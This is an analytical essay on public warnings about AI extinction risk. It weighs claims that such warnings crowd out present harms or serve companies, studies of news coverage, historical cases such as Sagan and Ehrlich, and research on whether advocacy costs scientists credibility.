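### Extinction or present harms?

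The March 2023 pause letter also drew criticism from people who want tighter control of AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds. They argued that companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted rules requiring companies to label synthetic content and disclose their training data.

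Many of these critics add that talk of extinction helps the companies. It makes their products sound impressive and draws attention away from harms for which they might be liable today. It can also lead to rules that favour large companies. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to license the most powerful models, and OpenAI can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can.

Experiments have found no consistent sign that extinction headlines make the public care less about present harms. Official agendas are a better place to look for this effect, because a summit has a limited number of sessions. Before the Bletchley meeting in 2023, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and rights groups, complained that it had sidelined the people AI was already affecting. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus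 on bias or freedom of speech. This gives the critics some support, but extinction warnings are not the only explanation, because the government was also trying to stay close to the new Trump administration, which disliked work on bias.

The claim that warnings serve companies is harder to test. If OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic harm, but all three opposed it. A critic can answer that companies like the warnings only until someone proposes a law based on them. Trump made the opposite accusation about what the warnings do for business, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

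Anthropic's leaked share prospectus shows why the motives behind a warning are hard to judge. Basu reports that it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that Anthropic was either sincere or marketing itself. But Anthropic evidently did not expect the warning to scare investors away.

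The two camps could support some of the same remedies. Outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection would help expose both biased systems and uncontrollable ones. A pause on advanced models, however, would do much less about the biased systems already in use.

### How the news framed AI

Extinction warnings do not appear to have crowded other harms out of news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles. Risks to society, such as lost jobs and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9 percent. Environmental harm received less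 coverage than existential risks, appearing in 1.9 percent.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent), so the subject did not begin as a left-wing cause. These figures are approximate, because paywalls and dead links kept most of the original articles out of the sample, and the model had plainly misclassified about 15 percent of the 1,060 examples the researchers checked. They also pool almost three years, so the average could hide a brief surge of extinction stories in the spring of 2023.

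Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, come closer to measuring a change. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used software to label what each sentence about AI described, such as a statement, a warning or a risk. Monthly articles rose from 132 to 842, and warnings became up to three times as common relative to other kinds of language.

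For each period, two people also read 200 sentences about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. But the share of sentences about threats with no indication of what might go wrong also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

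This comparison does not test the effect of the famous warnings. The later period includes the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, but it ended a day after the extinction statement, and ChatGPT would have prompted many stories about cheating and fraud even without the warnings. Comparing coverage in the weeks just before and after each warning would help separate the warnings' effects from ChatGPT's. The growth in mentions of vague threats still suggests how a warning becomes easy to reinterpret, since readers who learn only that AI is dangerous can supply their own idea of the danger.

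### When scientists kept control

Scientists have kept control of how a warning is interpreted more easily when the danger had only one obvious remedy. DuPont tried to portray the ozone dispute as an attack on a valuable industry, but if CFCs were destroying ozone, the only real answer was to cut their production. By contrast, smaller arsenals, more accurate weapons and a missile shield could all be presented as solutions to nuclear winter, and the Pentagon chose the ones it preferred. AI is more like nuclear winter, because people who accept that it is dangerous can still favor a pause, outside audits or a race with China.

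Warnings were also harder to reinterpret when scientists controlled the work or the measurements. The biologists at Asilomar could limit their meeting to laboratory accidents because they would be the ones resuming the experiments. In the dispute over fallout, scientists had measured strontium-90 in children's teeth, so Edward Teller could not deny it was there, though he could still argue that low doses were harmless.

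Even when a warning's framing lasts, it can limit what scientists achieve. Campaigners against fallout appealed to children's health, but this gave governments little reason to stop building bombs once nuclear tests had moved underground.

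## Does public advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Critics who called the alarm over AI a "psyop" wanted people to stop trusting the researchers behind it. Many scientists fear they would lose that trust just by taking a side. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 58 percent of scientists were willing to engage in advocacy but only 29 percent did. Some lacked the time or skills, and others worried about their credibility.

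Fellow scientists, the public and officials judge a speaker differently. An astronomer who is popular with television viewers may have less credibility with colleagues, and a senator may disagree with both groups.

### Sagan and his colleagues

In 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences considered Carl Sagan for membership. Diamond (1997), in *Kinship With The Stars*, says a postal ballot put him among the 60 candidates with the most votes, whom the Academy usually admits without further discussion. But opponents forced a debate and a separate vote. Sagan needed two-thirds and got barely half, according to Morrison (2007) in *Man for the Cosmos*. The astronomers had backed him. Benford, in *Popular & Pilloried*, says the opposition came from members in other fields, notably particle physics, who disliked his public persona.

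This prejudice is now called the "Sagan effect". The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, quoted in the National Academies' *The Case for the Science Popularizer* (2024), defines it as the perception that popular, visible scientists are worse academics than those who stay out of public debate.

Morrison (2014), in *Carl Sagan*, counts more than 300 papers by Sagan, or roughly ten a year. The historian of science Michael Shermer puts the rate at one a month and calls the effect a "chimera" in Sagan's case. But Sagan wrote most of his papers with co-authors and usually left the details to them, so a member could have thought him prolific without thinking him distinguished. Morrison considers the research record more than adequate, but he was one of Sagan's first doctoral students.

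The vote also came a year after Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires, and after a decade of political fights over nuclear weapons. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can tell whether members were punishing his fame, his politics or his mistake. Two years later the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, partly for popularising science, so it evidently did not object to popularising itself. Morrison suspects the Academy was partly making amends. Sagan was hardly famous when Harvard refused him tenure in 1967, six years before his first appearance on *The Tonight Show*, though people also cite that refusal as an example of the effect.

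Larger studies don't support the belief that popularisers are weaker scientists. *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) covered 3,659 researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who had done any popularising over three years published 2.38 papers a year, compared with 2.28 for the whole group. That small advantage probably reflects seniority, because senior scientists did more popularising, and among scientists of the same rank popularising had no clear link to citations. Popularising had almost no effect on careers. Bentley and Kyvik (2011) also found a positive relationship between output and public engagement in 13 countries, according to *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*.

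These studies cover ordinary outreach, such as school talks and newspaper interviews, so they can't show what happens to the rare scientist who becomes a celebrity or campaigns against a government. The evidence of backlash against well-known scientists is mostly personal testimony. For *Scientists Should Speak Out More*, Martinez-Conde and Macknik interviewed researchers who suspected colleagues of jealousy. The primatologist Frans de Waal told them that much of the criticism "happens behind your back". Martinez-Conde's head of department once complained that publicity had overshadowed her research. These accounts are believable, but scientists whose fame caused them no trouble have less reason to describe their experience.

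### What the public tolerates

For an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The versions ranged from a recent finding about carbon dioxide to demands for particular policies. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that people found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only described evidence. They also still trusted him when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations.

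A scientist's credibility fell slightly, and only when he called for more nuclear power stations, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. A press release on ScienceBlog suggests that people object when a scientist endorses a specific position. But his call for limits on coal plants was just as specific and didn't lower his credibility, so people more likely objected to nuclear power itself.

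Kotcher's team tested single posts, a mild form of advocacy, and did not test rallies, civil disobedience or attacks on a political party. Participants rated all six statements as more scientific than political. Conservatives trusted Wilson less whether or not he advocated anything.

In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues ran a similar test on 996 Dutch adults, using an article about replacing garden paving with plants. On average, readers rated the author's credibility between 5.1 and 5.3 out of seven in every version. The scores were slightly higher when he urged people to act and mentioned that he had removed his own paving, mainly because he seemed more caring. Readers who were less worried about climate change trusted the advocate a little less than the neutral author. The advocacy did not make readers feel more inclined to green their gardens. Garden paving is an uncontroversial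 subject, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a scientist who wanted to ban superintelligence.

Surveys suggest that many people want scientists to take part in politics. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Van Sebille and colleagues report that a majority in almost every country wanted scientists involved in policymaking. They also describe an earlier Cologna survey in which 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. In that research, advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest. People may approve of advocacy in general but resent it from a scientist who opposes their party.

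Partisan endorsements damage credibility more. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, randomly assigned people to learn about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and requested far fewer of its articles on vaccines. They also lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

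Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, measured how scientists lose more credibility as their advocacy becomes more partisan. They showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political posts based on real tweets, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|
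| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower |
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower |

Most of the loss of credibility was among people on the other political side. Democrats trusted Democratic and neutral scientists about equally, and Republicans generally favoured moderate Republicans. A scientist who only wants to reach one party may therefore lose little by taking its side, but a treaty or a lasting law usually needs support from both.

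A general call to prevent a disaster does little harm to a scientist's credibility because almost everyone shares the aim. A demand for a particular policy also involves values and costs on which the scientist has no special authority, so listeners judge it partly by whether they already like the policy. If a scientist supports a party, its opponents have a reason to suspect that the scientist would bend the evidence. Alabrese and colleagues cite a theory that people penalise unwelcome messages most when they can't check the speaker's accuracy later, and warnings about human extinction are among the hardest claims to check.

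The same demand can also damage a scientist's credibility more once the subject turns partisan. In October 2020, an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised intention to take a COVID vaccine by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties, according to *Endorsements vs. information*. Fauci later became a partisan figure. Worry about AI has begun to divide liberals from conservatives, so AI scientists may lose less credibility by asking for regulation now than in a few years.

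However, scientists may overestimate how much credibility they lose through advocacy. The 128 surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues expected a larger loss than the experiments found. Staying silent may also reduce trust. Caplan (2025) argues in *How stupid has science been?* that the public is reluctant to defend American scientists against government cuts partly because those scientists have shown contempt for public communication. This is an opinion and would be difficult to test.

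### What officials think

There is much less evidence about officials. The senior House Democrat who was unpersuaded by Jacob Coxon's warning told Solender that "anyone who has come to me with extreme predictions" usually loses credibility, which suggests that the lawmaker was thinking of private conversations as well as viral posts. If so, presenting an extreme forecast through an expert channel would not protect a scientist's credibility. But this is one anonymous politician, and many others took the same warning seriously.

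No published experiment appears to have tested whether campaigning in public makes legislators trust scientists less. The closest evidence is a test by Alabrese and colleagues on 135 journalists, who, like legislators, decide which experts are heard. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5 percent less credible, though the 5 percent difference could be due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, so politicians with different loyalties might react differently.

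Sagan's case suggests that officials may value a famous scientist whom colleagues dislike. In Scientific American's *Carl Sagan's Extraordinary Career*, a former student recalls that astronomers who disparaged Sagan would contact him when Congress threatened their spacecraft missions. They at least believed that lawmakers still listened to him. Officials can also withdraw access from scientists they believe, as Nixon did with his outspoken science advisory committee. An experiment on credibility would not measure that loss of access.

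### Paul Ehrlich's famines

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The book sold slowly until Paul Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* in 1970. He returned about 20 times, and the book sold more than two million copies.

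Famines killed people in the 1970s, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than forecast. High-yield wheat and rice, along with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests faster than population grew. Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated how fast the new crops would spread, but maintained that the book's basic argument was right. He could not easily say that his warning had prevented the famines he forecast, because he had written that no programme could prevent them.

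In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered a bet on raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

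The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Metal prices depend on recessions and new mines as well as scarcity, and economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices also don't measure hunger or the loss of species, which were his main concerns.

Ehrlich's colleagues did not punish him as they had punished Sagan. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1985, well after the famines he predicted had failed to occur. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he received a MacArthur fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology. His standing among biologists rested on earlier research, including work on how butterflies and plants evolve together. His failed predictions did more harm to other people, because opponents of later environmental warnings still bring them up, as *Reason*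 did when it attacked nuclear winter in 1985.

Ehrlich's critics also hold him partly responsible for forced sterilisation. In 1976–77, India's government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure from officials who could withhold pay, housing or land. Ehrlich had earlier written that America should have helped when an Indian minister proposed sterilising all men with three or more children, and called it "coercion in a good cause".

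But India had begun its family planning programme in 1952, and President Lyndon Johnson was already using food aid to press India on birth control before the book came out. The historian Matthew Connelly traces the wider movement to foundations, governments and UN agencies that were active years earlier. China's one-child policy of 1980 had different intellectual origins. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh attributes much of its design to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had come across European population models in 1978.

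*The Population Bomb* is therefore very unlikely to have caused either policy. It probably made compulsion more respectable among Western readers and donors. Internal papers from American aid agencies or the World Bank could show whether officials relied on the book. Even a small contribution would be serious, because a mistaken warning that governments believe can harm millions of people, while a loss of credibility harms mainly the scientist.

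### Warning of a disaster that may not happen

Ehrlich presented famine as a near certainty, so events in the 1970s could prove him wrong. Most warnings about existential risks are about events that the scientist thinks unlikely, which makes the warnings hard to refute. Suppose a scientist puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent, and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the scientist gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 99 percent, so it favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. If the scientist had put the chance of a catastrophe at 90 percent, the same outcome would favour the sceptic by a factor of almost ten.

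A scientist who gives a disaster a low probability has not been proved wrong if it doesn't happen, but critics can fairly ask what would prove the forecast wrong. The problem is worse for human extinction, because no one would survive to see the forecast come true.

One answer is for scientists to forecast earlier steps that people can check. The Chicago scientists of 1945 did this when they estimated, fairly accurately, how soon another country could build an atomic bomb. An AI researcher could similarly say which abilities or failures should appear by a given date if the danger is real, and promise to lower their estimate of the danger if they don't appear. Astronomers did something similar with asteroid 2024 YR4. They published the odds of an impact throughout, so the public could see that new measurements had changed the estimate.

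Scientists should also say beforehand which actions would prevent the disaster. Otherwise they can claim success whenever nothing happens, and sceptics can call every successful precaution a false alarm. Chemists who warned about CFCs could point to measurements showing that chlorine levels fell after governments cut production, which is much better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe.

Careful wording only helps if it reaches the audience. Morrison recalls that Sagan kept his Kuwait forecast conditional, but the press widely reported it as a prediction of doom. Three of his four co-authors on the nuclear winter paper had not accepted the forecast, yet its failure also damaged the credibility of their theory. Headlines may be more likely to keep a number than the word "could", though nobody appears to have tested this on warnings about extinction.
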